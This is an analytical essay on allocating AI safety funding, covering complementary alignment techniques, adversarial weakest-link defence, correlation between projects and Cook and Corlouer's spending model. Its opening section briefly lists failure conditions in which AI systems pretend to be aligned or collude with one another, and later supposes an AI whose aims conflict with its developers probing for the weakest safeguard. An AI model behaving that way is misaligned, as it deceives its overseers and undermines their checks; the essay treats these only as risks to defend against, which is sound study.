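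They then ask how far this is a problem for AI alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers may be unwilling or unable to accept the added expense or lost performance that comes with a technique, which Dung and Mai call a safety tax. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Systems may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or may collude with one another. Training a system on one narrow task may cause it to misbehave on many others. Judging a piece of work may be little easier than doing it. Systems may generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

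| Technique | How it works in outline | Failure conditions, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a system's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
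| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and training passes the combined skill to a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques have a low safety tax and share almost all their failure conditions, because they rely on the standard way of training AI models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure conditions but a high safety tax. Debate and representation engineering make a promising pair. Debate might expose a system that only pretends to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering holds up under four conditions that could undermine debate. The only condition in the comparison that threatens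 both is dangerous generalisation, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

We can treat each condition as a route and each technique that withstands it as a layer on that route. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an independent 30% chance of arising, that catastrophe follows if any condition arises that no technique in use withstands, and that the unclear cases count as failures. With no techniques, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 8%. Representation engineering alone adds 41 percentage points and debate alone adds about 4, but together they add 62, so they are complements. Human feedback alone adds 9 points and AI feedback alone adds 4, but together they add only 9. AI feedback is a substitute here because it withstands only conditions that human feedback also withstands.

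This explains why a funder might prefer a less reliable technique. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques whose failures are unlike those of the others, even if they fail more often. If an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails independently 30% of the time cuts the joint failure rate to 3%. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, cuts it only to 5%.

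Influence complements research on techniques with a high safety tax much more strongly than research on techniques with a low one. Human feedback makes AI products more useful, so companies adopt it without persuasion. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than conventional systems for the foreseeable future, so research on it may achieve little unless someone persuades developers to accept the loss or a government pays for the work. Dung and Mai consider political action central to increasing willingness to accept a safety tax.

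Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument, with no new experiments. A failure condition is one under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so the counts in the table can't be used to rank the techniques by safety. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. In the table, iterated amplification has no problems with pretence or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They leave out safeguards such as monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail in different ways. It also isn't clear that every pair of techniques could work in the same system, since some of them require a different way of building AI altogether.

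An experiment with AI-written programs suggests that buying safeguards from several developers doesn't by itself make their failures independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the study, in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five AI coding agents, using 23 models, write 48 programs to the same specification. Many of the programs failed in the same circumstances. However, these were ordinary programs, and alignment techniques may differ more from one another than the programs did.

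### An adversary who picks the easiest route

A criminal might look for the weakest defence, and so might an AI system whose aims conflict with those of its developers, whereas accidents involve no such search. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of attempts on one route and 60% on another. The table compares what happens when the danger comes by one route at random, when it comes by both, and when an adversary tries the weaker one.

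| How the danger arrives | Safety at 90% and 60% | Safety at 100% and 60% | Safety at 90% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance picks one route | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| The danger comes by both routes | 54% | 60% | 63% |
| An adversary picks the weaker route | 60% | 60% | 70% |

If the route is random, the payoff is an average of the two routes' values, and the funder can raise it by improving either route. An adversary would pick the weaker route, so the payoff is then the smaller of the two values, which is a Leontief function with the weaker route as the scarcest input.

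Layers on the same route can be substitutes, even against an adversary. Suppose an attacker must get past every layer on a route, and each layer adds to the cost of the attack. The layers on one route add 3 and 4, and those on another add 2 and 3. The attacker will take the second route, which costs 5 rather than 7. A funder can raise the attacker's cost by strengthening either layer on that route, because the two are perfect substitutes, but strengthening the first route would be a waste.

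*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes a contest of this kind over payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. The banks had correctly predicted that losses from lost and stolen cards in Britain would fall, but hadn't foreseen how quickly criminals would move to less protected routes.

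In Böhme and Moore's model, a firm faces 25 possible threats and chooses which to defend against. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest remaining threat if it is profitable. If the firm knows what each attack would cost the attacker, it does best to defend against the 11 cheapest, and no attacks follow. Defending against only ten of these would leave the attacker a profitable option.

The firm usually doesn't know exactly which link is weakest. If it can invest only once, a little uncertainty leads it to buy a twelfth defence, but a lot of uncertainty leads it to buy none, because it no longer knows where the money would help. If it can invest again later, it buys fewer defences at first and uses the attacks to learn where to add more. At the highest level of uncertainty in the model, it starts with three defences and is attacked in about a third of the rounds.

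Waiting is reasonable in that model because an attack costs the firm $25,000 and its asset is worth $1 million. A funder trying to prevent extinction can't wait for the first attack to reveal the weakest route. An adversary might also study the layers in advance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that someone trying to leave no survivors could anticipate plans for survival, which would weaken the resilience layer.

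Real attackers may misjudge the routes or lack the skills for some of them, so using the minimum somewhat overstates the problem. If the adversary in the table finds the weaker route only three-quarters of the time and otherwise takes the stronger one, strengthening the weaker route by 10 points adds 7.5 points to safety, while strengthening the other by the same amount adds 2.5.

A funder may benefit from paying to find the weakest route before anyone attacks. Suppose an adversary knows which of the two routes is at 60%, but the funder does not and can afford only 10 points of improvement. Putting all 10 into a randomly chosen route adds 5 points on average, and splitting them equally also adds 5. If the funder first hires testers who identify the weaker route, the same improvement adds 10.

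## Risk, correlation and uncertainty when returns interact

Two safeguards against the same danger do more good when they fail in different circumstances, so the usual advice to look for uncorrelated investments suits them. That advice can do harm when applied to research and influence, because these do more good when they succeed in the same circumstances.

### Both, or at least one

Suppose a research project and an influence project each succeed half the time. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two results, each equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The product S₁S₂ is 1 only when both succeed, so its mean is the chance that both succeed. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. If the projects succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and have covariance c, then

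P(both) = p₁p₂ + c.

Adding p₁ and p₂ counts the cases where both succeed twice, so

P(at least one) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − c.

Covariance therefore raises one chance and lowers the other by the same amount. If each project succeeds half the time, each has a variance of 0.25, so the covariance c lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

| Correlation | Covariance | Both succeed | At least one succeeds | Average number of successes |
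|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect negative | −0.25 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| None | 0 | 25% | 75% | 1 |
| Perfect positive | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The payoff in the last column adds up the successes, so correlation does not change its expected value. *Supermodular Ordering* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2015) states the general principle that the expected value of a sum of separate payoffs depends only on each input's own probabilities. A risk-neutral funder therefore has reason to care about correlation only if the payoff is not such a sum.

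Many pairs of projects fall between these cases. If success in one project is worth a, success in the other is worth b, and success in both is worth a + b + k, the expected payoff is

ap₁ + bp₂ + k(p₁p₂ + c).

Each unit of covariance between two projects' successes adds k to their expected payoff, where k is their value together minus the sum of their values alone. The complementary projects worth 1 point each alone and 8 together have a k of 6. If each succeeds half the time, the pair is worth 1 point on average when their successes are perfectly negatively correlated, 2.5 when they are uncorrelated and 4 when they are perfectly positively correlated. The substitutes worth 4 points each alone and 5 together have a k of −3, so their average falls from 4 to 3.25 to 2.5 across the same three cases.

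Correlation can help or hurt less when the projects have unequal chances of success. With chances of 80% and 30%, both succeed 24% of the time if they are independent. Correlation can change that to anywhere from 10% to 30%.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, study an "at least one" payoff. In their model, society benefits only from the better of two research results, because a second discovery of the same thing adds nothing. They remark that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance, and that projects may then be negatively correlated.

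When only one project has to succeed, a funder can give up some quality for variety, as with alignment techniques that fail in different ways. Two independent projects with more than a 29% chance each do better than a perfectly correlated pair with a 50% chance each. If both projects must succeed, variety lowers the chance of success, and two independent projects need a 71% chance each to equal the correlated pair.

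Competing researchers may not vary their approaches enough. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the winner takes all the rewards. A team that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that the rival will succeed when the team fails. Society gains from that but the team does not, so both teams choose approaches that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin call this conclusion tentative and derive it for two similar teams. A grant-maker could encourage more variety. Krakovna mentions the idea of filtering proposals for quality and then holding a lottery, which would reduce the influence of tastes that the reviewers share.

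### Uncorrelated bets when time is short

Spreading money over uncorrelated approaches to AI safety makes sense when they are rival approaches to one problem, because a single success is enough. But remedies for different dangers are complements. Safety requires all of them to work, so it helps if their successes are correlated. If two remedies each work half the time, the chance of safety is 25% if they are uncorrelated and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Some people advise donors to diversify if advanced AI will arrive soon, as portfolio theory recommends, but they also point out that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, each needing its own remedy.

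Short timelines are a reason to fund several approaches in parallel, but they don't make low correlation between those approaches more valuable. If two independent approaches each have a 50% chance of success, a funder with plenty of time can try one and pay for the second only if the first fails. This succeeds 75% of the time and costs 1.5 projects on average. A funder in a hurry has to pay for both at once to get the same 75%. In either case, a second approach that fails whenever the first does adds nothing to the chance of success.

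When investments are complements, a lack of time mainly causes waste. A patient funder could wait to see whether the research worked before paying for influence, and would save that money whenever the research failed.

A good portfolio may need high correlation in some places and low correlation in others. Suppose future AI systems will be either kind A or kind B, with equal probability, and each project works only for the kind it was designed for. The funder pays for two packages, each with one research project and one influence project that promotes only that research, and needs only one package to work.

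| How the funder designs the packages | Chance that a package works |
|---|---|
| Both packages for kind A | 50% |
| One package for A and one for B | 100% |
| A research with B influence, and B research with A influence | 0% |

The second and third portfolios contain one project of each type, so a list of the four grants would look the same for both. The funder wants projects within a package to succeed together and the packages to succeed in different circumstances.

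### The supermodular order

When each project can only succeed or fail, one covariance is enough to compare two portfolios in which every project has the same chance of success. One covariance is not enough for more detailed outcomes, so Meyer and Strulovici (2013), in *Beyond Correlation*, compare joint distributions by their expected payoffs. One joint distribution ranks above another in the supermodular order if it gives every supermodular payoff at least as high an expected value.

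A simple operation moves a distribution up this order. Take a probability α away from "research high, influence low" and the same amount from "research low, influence high". Then add α to "both high" and α to "both low". Each input is as likely to be high as it was before, but the two now agree more often. If w is the payoff function, its expected value changes by

α × [w(high, high) + w(low, low) − w(high, low) − w(low, high)].

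The bracket is never negative for supermodular payoffs and never positive for submodular ones. In the first table of this section, moving from no correlation to perfect positive correlation is one operation with α = 0.25. Meyer and Strulovici prove that one distribution ranks above another exactly when a series of such operations turns the lower one into the higher. This holds for any number of inputs, although each operation involves only two of them at neighbouring levels.

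Correlation coefficients can mislead, as an example adapted from *Beyond Correlation* shows. Suppose a funder can choose between two plans, each with three equally likely outcomes. Under either plan, research and influence are each equally likely to turn out weak, moderate or strong.

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Weak research, moderate influence | Moderate research, weak influence | Both strong |
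| Plan 2 | Both weak | Moderate research, strong influence | Strong research, moderate influence |

An evaluator who records only whether research and influence are each strong will find a perfect correlation between them under plan 1 and a correlation of −0.5 under plan 2. An evaluator who records only whether each is at least moderate will find these two correlations swapped. If preventing catastrophe takes strong research and strong influence, plan 1 succeeds a third of the time and plan 2 never does. If moderate levels are enough, plan 1 still succeeds a third of the time, but plan 2 succeeds two-thirds of the time. Both payoffs are supermodular and they favour different plans, so neither plan is better under every supermodular payoff. To choose between the plans, the funder has to find out what level of each input is enough.

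If the supermodular order ranks two distributions, merging categories can't reverse the ranking. But the order leaves many pairs unranked, including any two different distributions with the same covariances.

Such pairs are easy to construct with three inputs. Suppose the work needs research, influence and engineers, and each succeeds half the time. If all three are independent, they all succeed 12.5% of the time. Now suppose research and influence are still independent, but the engineers succeed exactly when the other two both succeed or both fail. The covariance between any two inputs is still zero, yet all three succeed 25% of the time. If the engineers instead succeed only when exactly one of the other two does, the covariances are again zero, but all three never succeed together. The mean-variance rule uses only means, variances and covariances, so it can't distinguish these cases. *Increasing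 interdependence of multivariate distributions* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2012) shows that five ways of ranking dependence agree for two variables but not for three.

Covariances are a more reliable guide to how joint distributions rank when returns follow a normal distribution. In that case, if each input keeps the same distribution and no covariance falls, the new joint distribution ranks at least as high as the old one. For some other distributions, a larger covariance doesn't guarantee a higher rank. A common cause could raise covariances. For example, public alarm after an accident could attract researchers to the field and also make developers more willing to listen.

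The order only compares plans that leave each input's own prospects unchanged, but real choices often change them. *Beyond Correlation* extends the comparison to such choices for payoffs that also rise with every input. One plan is better under all such payoffs only if it gives each input at least as good a chance of reaching every level and also ranks at least as high after correcting for differences in those chances. For a particular payoff, stronger correlation between inputs can make up for worse individual prospects. If two projects must both succeed, a perfectly correlated pair with a 45% chance each is better than an independent pair with a 50% chance each, because the chance that both succeed is 45% rather than 25%.

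### Interaction and risk aversion in one formula

The financial rule treats correlation as a source of risk, and a funder who dislikes risk can add its penalty on variance to the portfolio with an interaction. Let w be the share that goes to research and let the inputs have means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance c. The funder knows the strength of the interaction, k, and maximises

m₁w + m₂(1 − w) + kw(1 − w) − (L/2)V,

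where V = w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c, and L measures the dislike of risk. (L is twice the λ used earlier, which makes the result tidier.) Since k is known, the interaction adds nothing to the variance. The slope with respect to w is

m₁ − m₂ + k(1 − 2w) − L[wv₁ − (1 − w)v₂ + (1 − 2w)c].

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms in w gives

w = [m₁ − m₂ + k + L(v₂ − c)] / [2k + L(v₁ + v₂ − 2c)].

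With no interaction, this formula reduces to the usual mean-variance answer, and with L = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula for a risk-neutral funder. It gives the best split only if the denominator is positive. Otherwise, the funder should put everything into whichever input gives the higher payoff alone. If the denominator is positive but w comes out above 1 or below 0, the best split is w = 1 or w = 0, respectively.

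Complementarity favours an even split, while risk aversion favours the split with the lowest variance, which may be far from even. The quantity v₁ + v₂ − 2c is the variance of the difference between the two returns, so it is never negative, and risk aversion never makes concentration more attractive than it would be if both inputs were riskless. A higher mean return on one input shifts money towards it, and a negative k favours concentration.

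The table gives research's share for means of 10 and 8, variances of 4 and 1, and no covariance. The split with the lowest variance gives research 20%.

| Interaction | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = −2 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| k = 0 | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| k = 4 | 75% | 54% | 36% |
| k = 8 | 62.5% | 52% | 39% |

Stronger complementarity moves money out of research when L is 0 or 1 and into research when L is 4. In the last column, a very cautious funder would otherwise hold too little of the risky input to make good use of the safe one.

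Complementarity also makes the best split less sensitive to correlation, so an error in estimating the covariance matters much less when the inputs are strong complements. At L = 1 and k = 0, going from no correlation to perfect positive correlation raises research's share from 60% to 100%, because holding both inputs no longer reduces risk enough to justify the lower return. At k = 4, the same change raises the share only from 54% to 56%.

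In this formula, positive correlation can only make the funder worse off, because the covariance appears only in the penalty. The interaction depends on how much money each input gets, not on the results. Suppose instead that it depends on the results, R₁ and R₂, and adds κw(1 − w)R₁R₂ to the payoff. The mean of R₁R₂ is m₁m₂ + c, so each unit of covariance adds κw(1 − w) to the expected payoff and Lw(1 − w) to the penalty. If κ and L are both small enough to make the extra variance from the product negligible, the funder gains from positive correlation when κ is greater than L. For a funder who maximises the probability of avoiding catastrophe, L is zero, so positive correlation between complements is good.

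### Not knowing which input is scarcest

Funding the scarcest input makes sense under fixed proportions, but the funder may not know which input is scarcest. Suppose there are no existing stocks of either input, and the funder has 10 units of money to divide between research, x, and influence, y, each priced at 1. The payoff is min(2x, y) if the problem needs more influence, and min(x, 2y) if it needs more research.

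| Research and influence | If it needs more influence | If it needs more research | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.33 and 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6.67 and 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 5 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the second and fourth rows, the scarcest input is influence in the first case, which makes the payoff y, and research in the second, which makes it x. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected payoff is (x + y)/2, which is 5 for every split in that range. The inputs are therefore perfect substitutes in expectation over that range, even though neither can replace the other in either case. Only the even split removes the risk, and it does so without lowering the expected payoff, so a risk-averse funder should choose it. A risk-neutral funder has no preference among these splits.

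If there is a 60% chance that the problem needs more influence, the expected payoff in the same range is 0.6y + 0.4x. A risk-neutral funder then chooses 3.33 of research and 6.67 of influence, for an expected payoff of 5.33, compared with a certain 5 from the even split. The funder's split is the best one for the likelier case, so even a funder who is certain that the problem needs more influence shouldn't give research less than a third of the money.

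If the funder could find out which case is true before spending, the payoff would be 6.67 for certain. At even odds, finding out would be worth up to 2.5 of the 10 units, because the remaining 7.5 would then yield 5. At 60/40, it would be worth up to 2 units.

An imperfect study is worth less than a perfect one, and may be worth nothing. At 60/40, a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time raises the expected payoff from 5.33 to 6. A study that is right less than 60% of the time should never change the funder's mind, so it has no value for this decision.

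Hiring flexible staff is another way to deal with the uncertainty. Suppose the funder can hire people who could work on either research or influence, and can assign them after learning which case is true. These staff cost 1.5 per unit instead of 1. The funder could buy 2.86 units each of research, influence and flexible staff, and get a payoff of 5.71 in either case. The best plan without flexible staff gives 5 at even odds, so some flexible staff are worth having at any price below 2 per unit.

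Firms make a similar choice when they invest in machines that can produce either of two products. *Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources* (Van Mieghem, 1998) finds that flexible machines can be worth their higher price even when demand for the two products is perfectly positively correlated, contrary to a common view in the literature. Their value also depends on differences in the products' margins and in investment costs.

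Agricultural economists have studied something close to the substitution in the table. A crop on a uniform plot may need nutrients in fixed proportions. Berck and Helfand (1990), in *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions*, show that adding up such responses over uneven inputs can give a smooth overall function, and they test two versions on corn data. Similarly, a funder who gives some weight to many possible bottlenecks may have a smooth expected payoff even though fixed proportions hold in every case.

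The general rule follows from the fact that another unit of an input raises the minimum only when that input is the scarcest. The expected gain from spending a dollar on an input is therefore

chance that the input is scarcest × what the dollar adds when it is.

The funder should equalise this product across all the inputs it pays for. (At a kink like the ones in the table, moving a dollar in either direction may make things worse before the products are equal.)

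The best split also depends on prices. Suppose the stock of research is 60 and a unit of payoff takes one unit of each input. Research costs 1 per unit, influence costs 3, and the funder has 60 units of money. If the stock of influence is known to be 40, the funder should buy 20 units of influence, which brings both inputs to 60. Now suppose the stock of influence is equally likely to be any value from 20 to 60. Influence costs three times as much as research, so under the rule it should be the scarcer input three-quarters of the time. The funder should therefore spend 7.5 on research and 52.5 on influence, which brings research to 67.5 and influence to an average of 57.5.

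| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Spend all 60 on influence | 55 |
| Spend 7.5 on research and 52.5 on influence | 56.25 |
| Learn the stock of influence first, then spend | 58.75 |

The best plan under uncertainty is to buy more research than the funder expects developers to apply, because research is the cheaper input and a surplus of it wastes less money. *Multi-Resource Investment Strategies* (Harrison and Van Mieghem, 1999) finds the same pattern for a firm that invests in several resources before it knows the demand for its products. The firm's best plan typically leaves some capacity out of balance, which is never optimal when demand is known. Unused research is therefore not proof that earlier funders made a mistake.

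### Regret when the payoff function is unknown

Every calculation so far has needed probabilities. A funder who has no idea how likely it is that research can replace influence could instead look for a plan that won't turn out to be very wrong. A plan's regret is the difference between the best payoff available and the payoff the plan gives. Under minimax regret, a rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the funder chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

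The funder from the earlier example has 60 units of research, 20 of influence and 30 of money, and pays 3 per unit for influence and 1 for research. The funder doesn't know which of the three payoff functions is right.

| How the funder spends 30 | Regret under Leontief | Regret under the square root of the product | Regret under the plain average | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on influence | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
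| Half on each | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All on research | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |

Splitting the money equally minimizes the maximum regret, even if the funder can choose any other split. If s is the share spent on research, regret is 10s under the Leontief function and 10(1 − s) under the average. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at s = 1/2. Regret under the square root of the product never exceeds 0.9, so it doesn't affect the choice.

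The even split depends on the price of influence. If influence cost 2 per unit, the two regrets would be 15s and 7.5(1 − s), and the funder should spend a third of the money on research. If it cost 1, spending everything on influence would be best or tied for best under all three functions, so the uncertainty wouldn't affect the decision.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, derives a similar formula for choosing between a familiar policy and a new one. If the familiar policy is worth W and the new one is worth somewhere between a low value and a high value, the share that should get the new policy is

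(high − W) / (high − low).

For instance, if an established programme would add 4 percentage points and a new one anything from 0 to 10, the new programme should get 60% of the money. The greatest regret is then 2.4 points, which occurs if the new programme adds either 0 points or 10. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, published the same year, Manski shows that minimax regret leads to divided allocations in a large class of problems.

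Another cautious rule, maximin, chooses the plan with the best worst case. In the table's example it would put all the money into influence, because the Leontief function, which assumes fixed proportions, gives the lowest payoff for every plan, and influence is the best purchase under that function. Leontief gives the lowest payoff whenever the functions are the equal-weighted means used here, since the smallest input is never greater than the average of the inputs. A maximin funder therefore acts as if proportions were fixed until evidence rules that out completely.

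The forum post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal that a maximin rule leads to a nearly even split when the uncertainty about every option is similar and high. The result doesn't apply to the running example, where all the uncertainty is about how the two inputs combine.

Minimax regret compares losses under different payoff functions, so the funder needs to express all the functions in the same units, such as percentage points of risk. If a unit of payoff under the average meant half as much reduction in risk as a unit under the Leontief function, the regret under the average would be 5(1 − s), and the best share for research would fall from a half to a third. Assigning probabilities to the functions and calculating an expected payoff would also require common units.

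Manski uses an imaginary disease, x-pox, to illustrate the appeal of dividing a population between treatments. The disease kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and giving both to the same person is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the population saves half for certain. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice. The case for dividing the population is stronger if a second wave of patients will fall ill, because the first wave reveals which treatment works.

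This guarantee depends on each patient's survival being separate from everyone else's. Suppose only one of two techniques can prevent a catastrophe, the funder doesn't know which, and each needs the whole budget to have any effect. Splitting the money equally is then certain to fail, and the regret is as large as if the funder had backed the wrong technique. Manski acknowledges that such interactions can make diversification impossible, and gives climate policy as an example. A government can apply different rules to different emitters, but all their emissions affect the same planet.

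Where diversification works, the funder can also repeat the calculation as evidence comes in. In Manski's example, a school district knows that its pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average, while the average with a new summer programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula initially assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme. As each year's results narrow the range, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. A funder worried about extinction would have to revise its allocation using earlier signs, such as whether developers have adopted the techniques it paid for.

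## Models of AI safety spending with interacting inputs

The examples so far divide one sum at one time. A real funder can also save, and what it buys may decay or become more expensive. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer made an early attempt to include all of this in a model that tracks a funder's money year by year and calculates the resulting probability that AGI goes well. Two more recent models study other pairs of safety investments and differ on whether such investments are complements.

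### From money to a probability of success

The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model holds capital M, which earns interest at a rate r. Each year it spends x_R on research and x_I on influence. Writing M′, R′ and I′ for the yearly changes in money, research and influence, and putting in the default inputs, the model is

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The exponents, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, make returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's spending on research buys only 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence buys 15% more influence. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $100 million spent on research in one year adds 4 units, while $10 million a year for ten years adds 20, before any decay. The funder in this model therefore has a strong reason to spread spending over time, even without the interaction between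 the two inputs.

Research decays by about 3% a year as the field moves on. Influence decays much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the developers a funder knows well may fall behind others. The factor I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for a funder who already has some, since trust tends to bring more trust. The factor c is the influence a dollar buys, relative to 2015. In the default inputs, competition for developers' attention cuts c to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually to 0.02, which makes influence fifty times as expensive as in 2015.

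The CES function introduced earlier then combines the two stocks into what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness, S. Its weight on research is γ (gamma), and ρ is 0.3 by default. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the probability of success is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is a logistic curve. It is nearly flat at first, is steepest at S₀, where the probability of success is 50%, and then flattens again. The number l sets how steep it is. By default, l is 0.15 and the probability of success would have been 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022.

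The arrival date of AGI is uncertain, so the funder maximises the average of Q over possible dates, weighted by probability. A discount of 2% a year accounts for the chance that another catastrophe makes the work useless. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. A numerical solver searches for the best spending schedule.

### Four values of rho

Cook and Corlouer ran the model with four values of ρ. Under their inputs, the field already has much more research than influence, after allowing for the weights. The table shows how much this imbalance matters at each ρ. Its middle column assumes, for illustration, equal weights and three times as much research as influence.

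| ρ | Units of research worth as much as one unit of influence | What the model recommends |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 177,000 | Spend fast to gain influence |
| 0.001 | 3 | High spending now can be best, even if AGI is expected around 2050 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | Roughly equal spending on each |
| 1 | 1 | Nearly everything on research |

At ρ = −10 the function is close to fixed proportions, so more research adds almost nothing until influence catches up. The funder should also spend faster, partly because influence gets more expensive every year, so waiting doesn't help much. Building influence quickly also takes a lot of money because the exponent is low, as does maintaining it when a quarter decays each year.

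The value 0.001 stands in for zero, which the program can't use because the CES formula contains 1/ρ. Research can make up for some missing influence here, but doing so is expensive. Cook and Corlouer describe a case with ρ near zero and a median arrival date of 2050 in which the funder still does best to spend heavily at the start. They call this a wager on short timelines. Spending early makes sense if influence decays quickly or if its price will soon rise for good.

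Research offers better returns and lasts longer, but influence is scarcer, and at the default of 0.3 these differences roughly cancel out. Each input gets about half of the spending this decade in all nine main scenarios, which combine three levels of difficulty with three timelines. Later, spending on influence falls faster than spending on research, probably because competition has raised the price of influence. Cook and Corlouer warn that other returns exponents could easily change these shares.

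At ρ = 1, the scarcity of influence no longer matters, and the funder buys whichever input adds more per dollar, usually research. After ten years, 74% of a unit of research is left, compared with 8% of a unit of influence.

Diminishing returns justify spending some money on influence even when the inputs are perfect substitutes. Suppose a funder splits $100 million in a single year and adds up the research and influence it buys. The best split is then $74 million for research and $26 million for influence. If influence is worth only a third as much per unit because it decays sooner, the best split becomes $92 million and $8 million. Complementarity therefore only partly explains the even split in the standard case.

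### What the S-shaped curve changes

If the stocks and the budget are fixed, the logistic curve does not affect the best split at a single date. The probability of success, Q, rises whenever preparedness, S, rises, so the split that maximizes S also maximizes Q. At the margin, a dollar of research or influence raises Q by the slope of the curve times what that dollar adds to S. The slope is the same for both, so it does not affect which dollar raises Q more.

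This argument assumes that the funder knows how much preparedness each split will produce. An even gamble between two levels of preparedness gives a higher chance of success than a certain level with the same average if that average is below the midpoint, and a lower chance if it is above. For example, with a midpoint of 30 and l = 0.15, a certain preparedness of 20 gives an 18% chance of success, while an even gamble between 10 and 30 gives 27%.

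The curve can also determine whether research and influence are complements. The cross-partial of Q is positive only if

(1 − ρ)/S > l(2Q − 1).

With the same midpoint and steepness and ρ = 0.3, this holds until the probability of success reaches about 57%. Beyond that, research and influence are substitutes when success is measured as a probability, because the curve is flattening and more of one reduces the gain from adding more of the other. The best split of a fixed budget stays the same throughout, as it did with xy and log x + log y earlier.

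The curve does change when a funder should spend and how much. A funder with a tenth of the default capital does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. One with ten times the default capital should start spending toward that part immediately, at a much higher rate. The discounted probability of success is about 9% for the poorer funder, 32% with the default capital and 67% for the richer one.

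AGI timelines affect the best spending rate most when the problem is hard, which in the model means a 4% chance of success at the start and a shallow curve. The funder should then spend about 35% of its capital a year this decade if the median date for AGI is 2030, but only about 5% or 6% if it is 2050. With an easy problem, the range is much narrower, from about 25% down to 15%. Money has no time to grow if AGI is likely soon, but if AGI is far off, a funder on the flat part of a shallow curve gains little by spending early.

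The curve can indirectly change how much goes to each input over the whole period by moving spending from one year to another. A dollar spent later buys less influence, but what it buys has less time to decay before AGI arrives.

### How much weight the results can bear

The model has about 40 inputs, and most of them are guesses. Only one of Cook and Corlouer made the estimates, spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The 90% confidence interval for the returns exponent on influence is 0.1 to 0.5. Doubling a year's spending buys 7% more influence with an exponent of 0.1 and 41% more with 0.5.

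The weight γ is hard even to guess because research and influence have no natural units. Measuring research in units half the size doubles R, so γ has to fall to keep the model's ranking of plans the same. The value of ρ doesn't depend on the units, so two funders could meaningfully discuss it.

Some of the facts have changed too. Cook and Corlouer's figure of at least $4 billion comes from an estimated $32.3 billion committed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. They suppose that roughly 15% of this total, about $4.8 billion, was for reducing AI risk. More than half of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of the model's publication. Without his money, 15% of the remainder is about $2.3 billion. The middle scenario puts the median date for AGI at 2040, in line with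 a public forecast from October 2022, but later forecasts give earlier dates. About half of the decade that the main results describe has passed.

Cook and Corlouer consider the lack of outside research the model's biggest weakness. In the model, research grows only when the funder pays for it, but in reality universities and companies also produce some. If research and influence are complements, free research from elsewhere would strengthen the case for buying influence. The model also doesn't allow influence to delay AGI, which is one of the main reasons a funder might want it.

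A simulation added to Cook and Corlouer's page a month after publication draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges. The best constant rate of spending was 4–6% of capital a year. When the rate was allowed to change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before and 6% after. The community was then spending at most 3% a year, so these results support faster spending. They don't show how to divide spending between research and influence, because the simulation fixed the split at 50:50.

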